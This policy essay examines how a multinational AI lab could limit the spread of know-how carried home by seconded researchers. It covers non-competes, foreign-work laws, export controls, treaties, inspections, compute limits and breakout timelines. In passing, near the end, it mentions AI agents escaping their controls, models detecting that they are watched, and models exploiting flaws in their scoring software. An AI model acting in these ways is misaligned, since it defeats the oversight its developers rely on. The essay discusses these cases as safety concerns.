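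Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional disadvantage?* that the same change drove inventors out of Michigan to states that didn't enforce non-competes, and that those with the most influential patents were especially likely to go. An AI lab would probably notice this first in recruitment. The bridge powers in the plan by Abecassis and colleagues would be trying to attract leading researchers home from places like California, where nobody can make them sign a non-compete, and the researchers with the most offers could most easily turn the lab down.

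Non-competes may also slow research outside the lab. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied American states that had made non-competes easier or harder to enforce. They estimated that a typical move towards stricter enforcement led to 16–19% fewer patents over the next ten years. Part of that drop could be because companies chose to keep some inventions secret instead of patenting them once their staff were less likely to leave.

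Some of the evidence favors non-competes. Evan Starr (2019) found in *Consider This* that American employers provide more training in states that enforce them, but also pay lower wages there. An employer has more reason to teach people who can't easily take what they learn to a competitor. A lab in Munich might open more of its compartments to an employee who had agreed to a paid two-year ban, but it would have no such reason to do so for a secondee due home in the spring.

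## Can states bind returning researchers, or each other, by law?

If a court in the secondee's own country won't enforce a contract against her, the member states could try to bind her by statute, or bind each other by treaty. Several states already restrict work for foreign governments by people with sensitive knowledge, but those laws would hardly affect a secondee, because she goes home to work for her own government. A treaty could bind that government. The other members would then have to check that it complied, and it is much harder to check what happens with people than with large computers.

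### Laws against working for another government

In October 2022 Britain warned that China had recruited up to 30 former British military pilots to help train its armed forces. Even if they took no documents with them, the pilots could explain how Western air forces fight. Australia investigated whether its own pilots were doing the same, and in 2024 it passed a law against such training.

Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024* requires former defence staff to get a permit before working for a foreign military or government body, which can include a state-controlled company. The minister must refuse a permit if they reasonably believe the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. Other Australians need a permit only to train foreign forces or officials in military tactics or in technology on a government list. The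 law is meant to protect skills as well as secrets. The Department of Defence says other countries want "the skills and knowledge our personnel learned" in their jobs.

The United States has a similar rule for people who have held especially sensitive intelligence posts, including contractors and staff on loan. It first required them, for two years, to report jobs with foreign governments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. In 2022 Congress added a ban on security-related work for those governments and the companies they control, now in the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense*. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712* reports that the directive implementing the ban addresses foreign access to former employees' "experience and expertise".

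Taiwan requires people doing state-funded work on core technologies to get permission before visiting China (Taipei Times, 2023).

| | Who is covered? | What needs permission? | For how long after leaving? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Former defence staff | Work for a foreign military or government body | The Act sets no limit, but the minister can exempt people after a time | 20 years in prison |
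| United States | Former staff in sensitive intelligence posts | Security-related work for a foreign government | 30 months, or for life for six countries, including China and Russia | 5 years in prison |
| Taiwan | People in state-funded work on core technologies | Travel to China | 3 years | A fine of NT$10 million (about $325,000) |

Defence Connect's *Safeguarding Australia’s military secrets* reports that the Australian law could affect people who left within the last ten years. The law's criminal penalties have applied only since August 2024 (West, 2024, *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets legislation*), so there has been little time for court cases. Court records would also miss much of the effect of all three laws, because someone who is refused permission usually turns down the job or the trip.

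South Korea mostly monitors its engineers. A law in force since 2022 lets the government look up when key researchers leave the country, which critics consider an invasion of privacy. When KED Global published *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks*, an official said the government had not yet asked companies for the information. Asia Business Daily's *'Core Technology' Companies Face Tougher Overseas Sales* describes an earlier plan that would have started with engineers who agreed to share their data, and set up a fund to reward key staff for staying.

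### Why these laws would miss a secondee

Suppose Australia lends a researcher to a multinational lab, and two years later she returns to a government institute in Canberra. The Australian Act exempts work for the Australian government, so she needs no permit. It also exempts work under a written agreement that Australia has signed, which would include a treaty founding the lab.

Suppose the lab is in Australia and the secondee is Dutch. She has never been on the Australian defence payroll, so the rule for former staff doesn't cover her. The Act applies abroad mainly to Australian citizens and residents, and she is neither once she has gone home. Australia could rewrite the law, but to enforce it, it would have to ask the Netherlands to extradite a Dutch citizen for working for the Dutch government.

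These laws are also least strict between allies. Australia's minister has exempted Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which together with Australia make up five of the nine founders in Forethought's proposed project. Neither the Australian nor the American law covers work for a private company unless a foreign government controls or largely finances it, so an employee could leave the lab for most commercial rivals without needing permission under either law.

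Such laws could still protect the lab against countries outside it. Each member could make it an offence for its citizens who had worked at the lab to join a non-member's AI programme without a permit. If a non-member offered our secondee a job three years after her return, she would need her government's permission to take it. Her government would have good reason to enforce the law, because it would lose her expertise too.

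### Export controls on advice

Governments also control exports of knowledge. Under the European Union's 2021 rules on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, technical assistance includes advice, training and passing on working skills, even by telephone. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to her country, even if she stays in the United States. China's new rules on outbound investment go further. According to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026), they forbid investors to transfer restricted technology by sending technical staff abroad or arranging training there.

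American prosecutors have used export controls against people who sold their expertise. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, helped China design an exhaust nozzle that made a cruise missile harder to detect. In 2011 a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison for this and other crimes. Three Americans who had worked in US intelligence or the military later did hacking work for the United Arab Emirates. The ban on such work did not yet exist, so prosecutors relied on export-control and hacking laws, and in 2021 the three agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million between them to avoid trial.

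Unlike the other laws, export controls could apply before a secondee learned anything. If a lab in California worked with controlled technology, it would need an export licence before a Korean secondee could join the team. The US government could refuse the licence or limit her to part of the work. This would give the host country a veto over what every foreign researcher learned, so the other members would probably insist on a general licence for all secondees. Export controls would then do little except stop her from passing the technology to a third country. The European rules are even more permissive, since they generally don't restrict technical assistance to close allies such as Japan and the United States.

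A government also has to decide which technologies to control, and AI methods change faster than most official lists. By December 2022, Taiwan's interior ministry had described how a committee would review trips to China (Taipei Times, 2022). The government announced its first 22 core technologies a year later (Mao, Yu and Tien, *Investing In... 2026*, 2026). If a multinational lab waited a year for governments to list a new training method, a home programme twelve months behind could already have found it.

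### Could a state stop her from travelling?

In 2026 China began to restrict travel by AI researchers at private companies. Bloomberg reported in May that leading staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. By September some spouses and children needed approval too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how many people the restrictions affect.

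A published regulation that took effect on 15 September is narrower. It lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken export-control or technology rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) note that this power has no fixed time limit, but that officials can't use it against someone solely because of their job or employer. Officials must also give written reasons, except where this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from actual cases.

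Most democracies would find it hard to copy these restrictions. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right by law if necessary for purposes such as national security. The UN committee that monitors the covenant thinks that knowing state secrets does not by itself justify a ban on leaving.

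In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered such a ban under a similar rule in the European human rights convention. Arkadiy Bartik had worked since 1977 for a Soviet, later Russian, agency that designed rockets and space equipment. He resigned in August 1996. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit him. The authorities refused to let him travel until August 2001, five years after he last had access to secret documents. Russian courts checked whether the documents were still secret, but not whether protecting them required keeping him in Russia.

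The European Court of Human Rights accepted that national security was a legitimate aim, but found no link between that aim and the travel ban. The ban dated from a time when the state also read people's letters and controlled their contacts with foreigners. By 1997 Bartik could have told a foreigner what he knew without leaving Moscow, so stopping him from visiting his father did not protect that knowledge. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the court found the same violation, and Russia had still not changed its law.

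The court's reasoning applies to a secret that someone could reveal over the telephone, such as a training setting, but it is less convincing for skills that people pass on by working side by side. Russia seems to have recognised this difference. According to the *Berkovich* judgment on lagen.nu, one man who knew state secrets had been able to travel for work because the task needed him in person. A government could therefore argue that it was stopping a researcher from moving abroad to work for a rival, not just from visiting her family. But the UN committee wants states to use the least intrusive measure that works, and banning her from one kind of job is less intrusive than keeping her in the country.

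A travel ban by the secondee's home state would harm a multinational lab, because it would keep her in the country where the lab least wants her know-how used. To protect the lab, the host state would have to stop her from going home, as the Soviet Union did with the Germans at Sukhumi. But the same article of the covenant protects her right to enter her own country, and her government would presumably want her back.

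Travel restrictions in a secondee's home country could unintentionally help the lab keep her. Bloomberg suggests that China's policy may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Similarly, a secondee who expected to lose her freedom to travel once she returned home might ask the lab for a permanent job.

### Keeping her off the next training run

A treaty could bind a returning researcher's government rather than the researcher. The Treaty of Versailles, for example, required Germany to stop its citizens from going abroad to train foreign forces, but from the late 1920s German officers advised the Chinese army anyway, formally as private citizens. The lab's member states would have a stronger reason to cooperate than Germany did, since they would have joined by choice and would want continued access to the lab's work.

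The most direct duty states could accept would be to keep returning researchers away from frontier training for, say, twelve months. A secondee's boss would then have to find her other work, so she would not have to choose between following instructions and keeping a promise to the lab, as she would under a non-compete. If her home programme was a private company, her government would first need to pass a law binding the company.

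With seven members and 150 secondees leaving each year, each country would have about 21 people under this restriction at any time. The other members could look for these people's names on research papers, or ask to see who had logged in to the computers used for large training runs. The best warning might come from a colleague who knew of a breach, so the treaty could let staff report one to the lab in confidence and forbid their employers to punish them.

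A login record would show that the returning researcher had worked on the system, but her institute could reply that she was only testing the model for safety. The treaty could avoid some of these arguments by listing the jobs she is allowed to do, such as teaching or adapting finished models for hospitals, and treating any other AI work as a breach. The Australian Act similarly forbids the work in general and requires a defendant who claims an exception to point to some evidence for it.

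If the other members proved that a country had committed a breach, they could stop it from sending its next two or three secondees. This would be proportionate, but it wouldn't address advice that a returned researcher gave informally, such as over lunch.

### A register of former staff

Members could also agree to report where their former lab researchers work and what they do, using the American law as a model. That law requires former intelligence staff to report relevant foreign jobs when they accept them and at least once a year afterwards. Each year Congress receives the number of people in such jobs, broken down by employer, foreign government and type of service.

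The lab described earlier would lose 220 people a year, so after ten years the register would contain 2,200 names. A small office could keep it up to date and check some entries against research papers, conference programmes and professional networking sites. It would be much easier to prove that a state had made a false entry than that someone had given advice, because the entry would be in writing. For a first offence, the members might publish the finding and ask the state to correct the entry. For repeated offences, they could stop taking the state's secondees.

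The register would also show where returning researchers gathered. If six former secondees who had worked in different compartments joined one government team within a few months, their country might be preparing a breakout. The same six spread across six universities would probably be nothing to worry about. A government could try to hide the team by leaving names out of the register or listing false jobs, but it would have to keep deceiving the researchers' friends and former colleagues at the lab.

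However, a register of people with valuable knowledge would be very useful to a spy or a recruiter. The lab could reduce that risk by keeping the names in one secure office and giving member states only the totals. The register would also need to comply with privacy laws in every member country, and the Korean objections to travel records suggest that some researchers would resent being listed.

### Interviews and inspections

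Members could let the lab's inspectors interview researchers after they went home. Interviewing each researcher twice in the first year after they leave would mean 440 interviews a year, or about two every working day. A team of perhaps a dozen inspectors could manage that, but researchers might not tell them much, because admitting to helping with a forbidden training run would mean accusing their own employers.

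The United Nations had this problem in Iraq. In 2002 the Security Council demanded private interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists, but many would talk only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. The secondee would have far less to fear from her government than those scientists did, but she would know that her next promotion depended on people with an interest in her answers.

Inspecting the institute's records might reveal more. Suppose the lab had kept a dated, sealed description of an unpublished method, and the institute adopted exactly that method three weeks after a secondee returned. If the institute had been working towards it for months, its records should show failed experiments and earlier versions. If it had run no such experiments, inspectors would have good grounds for suspicion, though not proof, because the secondee might have pointed her colleagues to a published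 paper. An institute with good AI agents could also run a plausible series of experiments overnight, so inspectors would have to check the dates carefully.

Inspectors would need to know the lab's methods well enough to recognise them, and they would see the home programme's methods too. They would soon know more secrets than most secondees. The lab would therefore have to employ its inspectors for a long time and give them cooling-off periods of their own.

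Governments may also be reluctant to ask for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. No government has used this power since the convention took effect in 1997, partly because a request would amount to a public accusation. A member government of an AI lab would also be accusing a business partner.

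### What should a breach cost?

A penalty deters a government only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is greater than the gain from a breach. If a breach is worth G to the government and the chance of being caught is p, the penalty F must be greater than G/p.

In the earlier example, a secondee's know-how cut the cost of a training run from $90 million to $30 million, so her government gains $60 million by breaking the rules. If there is an even chance the other members will catch it, a penalty of just over $120 million is enough to deter it. If they catch only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed $600 million. The members are unlikely to fine an ally that much over one researcher, so they would do better to improve detection.

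Withholding the lab's new results could be more realistic than a fine. If training efficiency triples every year, a government that lost access for six months and made no progress alone would need about 1.7 times as much computing as members with the latest methods. The penalty would grow with the length of the suspension, and the members could end it once the government complied. But a government already planning to leave would care much less about losing access, and a long suspension might make it more likely to go.

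Taking away votes is harder. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights only if the other members unanimously agree that it has seriously and persistently violated the EU's basic values. It has never done so, and for years Hungary and Poland protected each other from such a finding. In a lab where every government employs returning secondees, each would have a similar reason to be lenient with the others.

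Under Forethought's draft treaty, enforcement decisions need two-thirds of the votes, weighted by equity, and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any penalty against itself. A fairer rule would bar the accused government from voting and have an independent panel decide whether it broke the treaty. The panel's penalty could take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the other members voted to stop it.

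The World Trade Organization uses an even stronger version of this rule, in which a panel's ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. But the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges for years, so a country that loses a case can now obstruct the ruling by appealing to a court with no judges.

### Watching the computers instead

The members could check that each other's home programmes keep to a limit on the size of training runs, such as Forethought's 10²⁷ operations, instead of restricting the researchers. One H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 290,000 of these chips 100 days.

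That would be very hard to hide. The chips would use about 400 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and somebody would have had to sell or rent them to the government. By Abecassis and colleagues' figures for October 2025, all the computing power in the G7 countries outside the United States would have needed about a year to finish such a run. With the 100 million processor-hours a year under consideration for EFAI, the planned European lab, the run would take about seven years on chips like the H100.

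Finding the data centre wouldn't prove a breach, because its owner could claim that the chips were forecasting the weather or answering questions for millions of users. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, so that inspectors could later check these copies against the owner's account of what it had trained. The system would require changes to the chips' software and a way to track where the chips were, but inspectors wouldn't have to question anyone about their conversations. If the owner had lied, the other members could cut off its supply of new chips, which would also make another breach harder.

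The main difficulty is still that better methods would let a home programme do more within the limit. Forethought allows the project to change the limit as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep ruling out the same model:

| Years after the treaty starts | Limit needed (operations) | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
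| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

At first the members could watch a few dozen enormous sites. After five years they would have to watch every data centre with about a thousand chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. This could take much longer, because estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. A government could also split a training run across several smaller sites, though this usually makes it slower.

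How well a limit works also depends on what the secondee knows. The engineer who learned to keep 50,000 processors working together could hardly use that skill without attracting attention. But the researcher from the reinforcement learning team could use hers on a small cluster. Her institute's 500 processors would do fewer than 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, less than half the limit in the last row of the table. A limit low enough to catch her would also apply to many universities and start-ups with no connection to the lab.

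## Does know-how going home defeat the purpose of pooling?

That depends on why the governments founded the lab. If they wanted to share costs and rely less on foreign companies, researchers who bring skills home are part of the benefit. If they wanted a monopoly so that they could slow AI development at a dangerous moment, returning researchers could reduce the time available for slowing down. Governments might also want a joint lab to prevent any one country from dominating or to make AI safer. Returning know-how could help or hurt both aims, depending on who gets it and what computers they have.

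The two proposals for such a lab have different aims. Abecassis and colleagues count "improved domestic AI ecosystems" among the advantages of a partnership, so they want members' own companies and institutes to get better at AI. Forethought wants the project to have "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing AGI, and its members would agree to stop frontier training anywhere else. If a secondee went home and helped her institute plan a better training run, that would serve the first aim but could undermine the second.

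### Sharing the cost

Abecassis and colleagues think that a middle-sized country on its own must either rely on American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers could copy its data or cut it off, or use less AI and fall behind. A joint lab would give its members models that no outsider could take away. Their companies could then concentrate on post-training and industry-specific applications. Someone who had spent eighteen months in the lab's reinforcement learning team would be ideal for teaching them, so making her wait a year before she started would be odd under this plan.

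They argue that the lab would be worth having even if it never reached the frontier, partly because of "CERN-like spillovers" into members' economies. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, and many of the people it trains later use their skills in industry at home.

CERN can be this generous because its members can't use what their people learn there to replace it. A physicist who returns to Portugal may know a great deal about the Large Hadron Collider, but Portugal won't dig a 27-kilometre tunnel to build its own.

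The largest AI training runs may soon be almost as far out of reach. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the computing cluster $20.6 billion, though they caution that these figures simply extend past growth rates. If seven members split the bill equally, each would pay about $0.9 billion for the run and $2.9 billion for the cluster. A returning secondee could stop her home programme from wasting money on outdated methods, but even with the lab's best methods, the programme would have to pay the lab's full bill alone. Her know-how would therefore do little to remove the reason for sharing the cost.

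Know-how going home might do more to defeat the purpose of pooling where the work is cheaper, as happened with Eurochemic. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert report for the International Atomic Energy Agency on whether countries should run sensitive nuclear plants together, looked at how earlier joint ventures had turned out. Thirteen European countries founded Eurochemic in 1959 to recover plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, and its plant in Belgium ran from 1966 until the mid-1970s. The company also trained people from the member countries, which were free to build their own plants. By the time Eurochemic closed, larger national plants in some of those countries were competing with it.

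The IAEA experts consider Eurochemic a success by its own standards, because its founders wanted a training centre that would help start an industry. The experts don't recommend it to anyone who wants to stop a technology from spreading. It is hard to say how far the staff it trained contributed to its closure, since nuclear power was growing more slowly than expected and Europe had too many reprocessing plants. But an AI lab could lose support in a similar way. Once members had learned to do their own post-training, some might ask why they were still paying the lab to do it, although members would still need the lab for the largest runs.

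### Buying the product without the technology

A member that only wanted secure access to good models could do without the know-how. France offered its partners a deal like this in the 1970s through Eurodif, which enriched uranium at a single plant in southern France. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran each paid for a share of the plant and could take the same share of the enriched uranium. Only France knew how to make the porous membranes used to enrich it.

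Urenco's partners chose to share, and each had equal access to improvements in centrifuges. A later treaty, published by the UK Government, defines centrifuge technology to include know-how as well as equipment.

The IAEA experts thought Eurodif was the better model for preventing the spread of the technology, because its foreign partners learned nothing sensitive. But they doubted many countries would want to join on those terms. A country with ambitions would want some say in how the plant was run and a chance to learn.

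Without the know-how, Eurodif's partners also found it difficult to look after their investment. When France decided to replace the membranes with centrifuges, the other shareholders could vote on the general idea, but they couldn't examine the technical risks and had to trust France's confidential assessment. Uranium enrichment requires such a decision once in a generation. An AI lab might have to decide every year or two whether to spend billions on a new kind of model, and a member without frontier researchers would have to rely on someone else's judgment each time.

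Two of Eurodif's partners also found that they had bought more than they needed. Italy had taken 23% of the output, but its nuclear programme slowed and it had to pay for uranium it couldn't use. Iran had the same problem, though it eventually got most of its money back. Iranian officials have since cited the Eurodif affair as a reason to enrich uranium at home, but Iran had other motives as well, so they may be overstating its importance. Although France kept its enrichment technology from Iran, a shareholder, Iran began enriching with a better one, using centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from Urenco's Dutch partner.

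The IAEA experts concluded that Urenco's approach suits partners who already have their own know-how, and Eurodif's suits a group in which most members do not. An AI lab could use both. Members with strong national programmes could send researchers, while countries with little AI industry could pay for a share and receive access to the models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, takes the shareholder approach much further. He suggests that governments and private investors around the world should be able to buy shares in an ordinary AI company, which would give them votes and a share of the profits without having to send any staff. But he admits that a country like China might carry on with its own project even if it owned a large stake, because it couldn't be sure the company's home government would let it buy the best models.

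### A monopoly that leaves time to slow down

Forethought wants a monopoly mainly for the period when AI systems start to improve themselves quickly. A developer with no close rivals could stop to test its safeguards, and Forethought thinks that pausing for even a few months at a time could be extremely valuable. The developer could also work first on applications with less military or economic value, and refuse to develop some dangerous ones.

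Bostrom explains that this depends on having a lead, because a developer that stops to work on safety while another is close behind may lose the race to someone less careful. A secondee who helps her home programme catch up therefore reduces the time the lab can spend on safety, even if nobody at home means any harm.

The loss would be much greater if progress sped up. Forethought mentions algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year as an example of what a government might face. At that rate, they would become 2.6 times more efficient in one month and nearly 18 times more efficient in three. A cooling-off period would then make her old methods outdated within weeks, but a single conversation during those weeks could be worth more than a whole secondment is today. But AI agents would probably be making most of the discoveries by then, so she might understand only a few of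 them.

Members could accept that know-how will spread and rely on the ban on frontier training to preserve the monopoly. They would need the ban, since founding a joint project does not stop anyone from starting another. Bostrom points out that Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought models its project, never had a monopoly. The Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik, and several countries launched satellites of their own.

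The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 relied on a ban in this way. Written for the American government by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, it proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every plant that made material for bombs. Countries could still do harmless atomic work, such as medical research. A government found running its own uranium mine would be in breach whatever it meant to do with the uranium, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out its intentions.

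The plan also gave the authority the job of leading research, including research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would recognise a new danger before anyone else. Its plants would be in several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not get far ahead of the others. Oppenheimer and his colleagues knew that the basic science would spread. They wanted to control the ore and the plants, which a returning scientist could not take home.

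The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. For AI, the closest equivalent to uranium ore is a large supply of advanced chips.

### How much faster could a member break out?

Suppose a member state decides to leave the lab and train an equally good model alone. In this invented example, it needs 12 months to get enough chips. Meanwhile, its researchers spend nine months relearning the lab's methods. Training takes four months and can't start until the state has both the chips and the methods, so the state finishes after 16 months.

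If returned secondees cut the relearning from nine months to three, the state still finishes after 16 months, because it has to wait for chips. But if it had the chips all along, the secondees would shorten the total from 13 months (nine of relearning and four of training) to seven.

More generally, if getting chips takes C months, learning the methods takes M and training takes R, a breakout takes max(C, M) + R months, where max(C, M) is whichever of the two is longer. The table uses the same nine, three and four months as before:

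| Time needed to get the chips | Breakout without returnees | Breakout with returnees | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 16 months | 16 months | None |
| 9 months | 13 months | 13 months | None |
| 6 months | 13 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| None, it has them already | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |

If the breakout began on the day the lab paused, the lab could stay paused for as long as the breakout took without falling behind. Even a seven-month breakout would leave time for the pauses of a few months that Forethought has in mind. But the other members would first have to notice the breakout and agree on a response. The IAEA experts hoped that the partners in a joint nuclear plant would have about three months to act if the host country seized it. If the lab's members took that long to act, they would use up nearly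 half of a seven-month breakout.

The first two rows of the table understate the harm from returnees, because they assume that researchers at home could rediscover everything the returnees know in nine months. If the home researchers' own methods instead needed 50% more computing than the returnees' methods, the returnees would reduce the number of chips required by a third. With chips arriving at a steady rate, the state would then have enough after eight months instead of 12, and would finish after 12 months instead of 16.

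The table also assumes that the first training run works. A team that had never managed a run of that size might have to start again and lose up to four more months. Somebody who had seen such a run go wrong might prevent this, and would save the same time however long the chips took to arrive.

Even so, returning know-how matters most where nobody controls the chips, and under either proposal some members would have plenty of uncontrolled chips. Forethought's draft treaty gives members the right to buy frontier chips, but it proposes kill switches only for the project's own data centres. Abecassis and colleagues expect the European Union to have five "Gigafactories" by 2027, with at least 100,000 AI chips each. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, one site could do a training run at Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days. A country that hosted one of these sites would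 be close to the bottom row of the table.

Forethought could reduce this risk by offering members computing time in the project's data centres instead of chips to take home. Members would probably find that less attractive, since one reason to own chips is that nobody else can switch them off. But the more the treaty lets members build their own computing power, the more it has to rely on cooling-off periods and job restrictions to slow a breakout.

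### Keeping any one country from dominating

Forethought also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, which it expects the project to build eventually. If one member seized the lab, the split weights and kill switches could stop it from using the models, but the other members would have no models either. Those members could start again more quickly if they had people at home who knew how the lab had built its models.

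They would also have more influence before anything went wrong. Forethought suggests that countries could press the United States to share control by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. The United States is more likely to take that threat seriously if the countries have a few hundred researchers who have already worked at the frontier.

But a country that can credibly threaten to leave might actually do so, and then try to dominate the others. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to build in checks and balances because each member will fear the others. A member confident it could manage alone would have less to fear, and less reason to accept limits on its own power.

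Know-how also does little to offset a large difference in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had nearly 14 times as much computing power as the other G7 countries combined. If methods improve threefold each year, those countries would need methods about 2.4 years ahead of America's to compensate, and people who learned their methods in the same lab as the Americans would have no lead. Returning researchers could help members stand up to a partner of roughly their own size, but members would need many more chips to stand up to the United States.

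Urenco shared a technology among its partners without making any of them self-sufficient. According to the IAEA experts, it reorganised in 1993 and concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands, and research in Germany. Any partner can leave the treaty with a year's notice and keep running the plant on its territory. But it would then have great difficulty making new centrifuges or improving the old ones, because it would have only one part of the expertise.

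The cap of three compartments out of eight could do the same for an AI lab, because no state could break away with experience of the whole process. At least three states would have to combine to cover all eight compartments. Members' ability to combine their know-how makes the cap weaker against leaks, but it helps prevent domination, because several members could together rebuild what one of them had seized.

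Forethought's split weights rely on much the same idea, but splitting protects weights better than it protects know-how. Nobody can guess the missing part of an encrypted file, while a good research team can often work out a missing part of the know-how in a few months.

Members also need people who would notice if another member was misusing the lab. The IAEA experts think that staff from several countries make a joint plant safer because they watch one another. For this to work at an AI lab, some of the staff have to understand the work they are watching. A government whose secondees only adapt finished models for hospitals has nobody who would realise that a training run was larger than officially recorded. If the lab keeps secondees away from its core methods, the permanent staff who work on those methods should come from several countries.

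### Which members would gain most?

The same know-how is worth more to a member with more chips. Suppose returning researchers bring methods that get 50% more out of each chip. A member with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 50,000, while a member with 500 gains 250, even if both lent the lab equally good people for equally long. The smaller member may even end up worse off if it went without a fifth of its best researchers for two years in exchange for that gain.

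The lab could compensate small members by letting their returned researchers use its computers for a year or two. A secondee who went home to an institute with only 500 processors could then still use her skills. The lab would also have a record of what she ran, which it wouldn't have if her government bought her a large cluster.

Some governments may join only because their people will learn something. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiated in the 1960s, promised states that gave up nuclear weapons "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA experts doubt there would have been a treaty without such promises. They also report that many of these countries feel cheated, because suppliers have since restricted what they will share. An AI lab that recruited members by promising to train their researchers, and later moved all those researchers to a sealed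 interface, could expect similar complaints.

For a lab that wants a monopoly, losing a capable member could be worse than teaching it. In the breakout example, a state with its own chips needs 13 months to catch up without the lab's know-how. If it stays outside, it can start whenever it likes without breaking a promise or facing inspections. If it joins, it may learn enough to catch up in seven months, but it will have agreed not to try, and it will lose access to the lab if the other members catch it trying. Which is safer depends on how well the members can detect a breach and how strongly they would respond.

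A lab could also offer money instead of knowledge. Forethought's project would pay its members a share of the profits. This might satisfy a country with little AI research of its own, but probably not France or South Korea, the sort of members a monopoly most needs to include.

### Should the lab send safety know-how home on purpose?

Whether spreading know-how makes AI safer depends largely on whether it improves programmes that would exist anyway or makes new ones possible. If each organisation that trains frontier models had a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each year, independently of the others, adding seven national programmes to the lab would raise the annual chance of at least one serious accident from 2% to about 15%.

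If the lab teaches all seven programmes what it knows about safety, and the risk from each of the eight developers falls to 1%, the total falls to about 8%. If the seven were going to train frontier models regardless, the lab has nearly halved the danger. But if they could only do so because of what returning researchers taught them, the lab has raised it from 2% to 8%. To bring the total back down to 2%, it would have to cut each developer's risk to about 0.25%.

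The numbers are made up, but they suggest that the lab should share what makes a model safer and be careful with anything that makes it easier to build. The two are often hard to separate. Researchers developed training on human preferences partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. The secondee's trick for stopping a model from exploiting mistakes in its scoring software would make her institute's models more honest and its reinforcement learning more effective.

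One way to decide is to ask whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would still want the information. Such a developer would want the scoring trick. It would have much less use for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a description of how another lab's agents escaped their controls, or a procedure for shutting down a run that is behaving strangely. The lab could send material like this to every member as soon as it was ready, though it might withhold some of the test questions so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

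If AI safety is anything like laser-building, written material will not be enough to teach it. Somebody has to notice that a test result looks wrong, or that a model seems to be detecting that it is being watched. Secondees who spent their time at the lab testing models would therefore be useful at home, with little loss to the lab. The lab could also send its own safety staff to work in national programmes for a few months at a time, beginning with those with the most chips.

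Governments may not welcome visiting safety experts. In 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan to guard its nuclear weapons. It had decided, because of legal restrictions, not to share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use. The Pakistanis also suspected that American technology might contain a secret kill switch. Members of an AI lab would trust each other much more than the United States and Pakistan did, but a national programme with something to hide would still see a visiting safety expert as an inspector.

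The members' companies might object for commercial reasons. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partnership will do well by selling AI that is more reliable than its competitors', so some of what the lab learns about safety would also be part of what it sells. The companies would be happy to receive this knowledge but would not want the lab to give it to rivals in California or Beijing. A lab that cared more about preventing accidents would give it to those rivals anyway, because it has no inspectors there and an accident could harm everyone.

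For developers outside the treaty, though, the lab should probably send documents rather than people, because it can check a document before sending it. A safety expert who spends three months with a rival's training team will hear about many problems she knows how to solve, and only some of them will involve safety.
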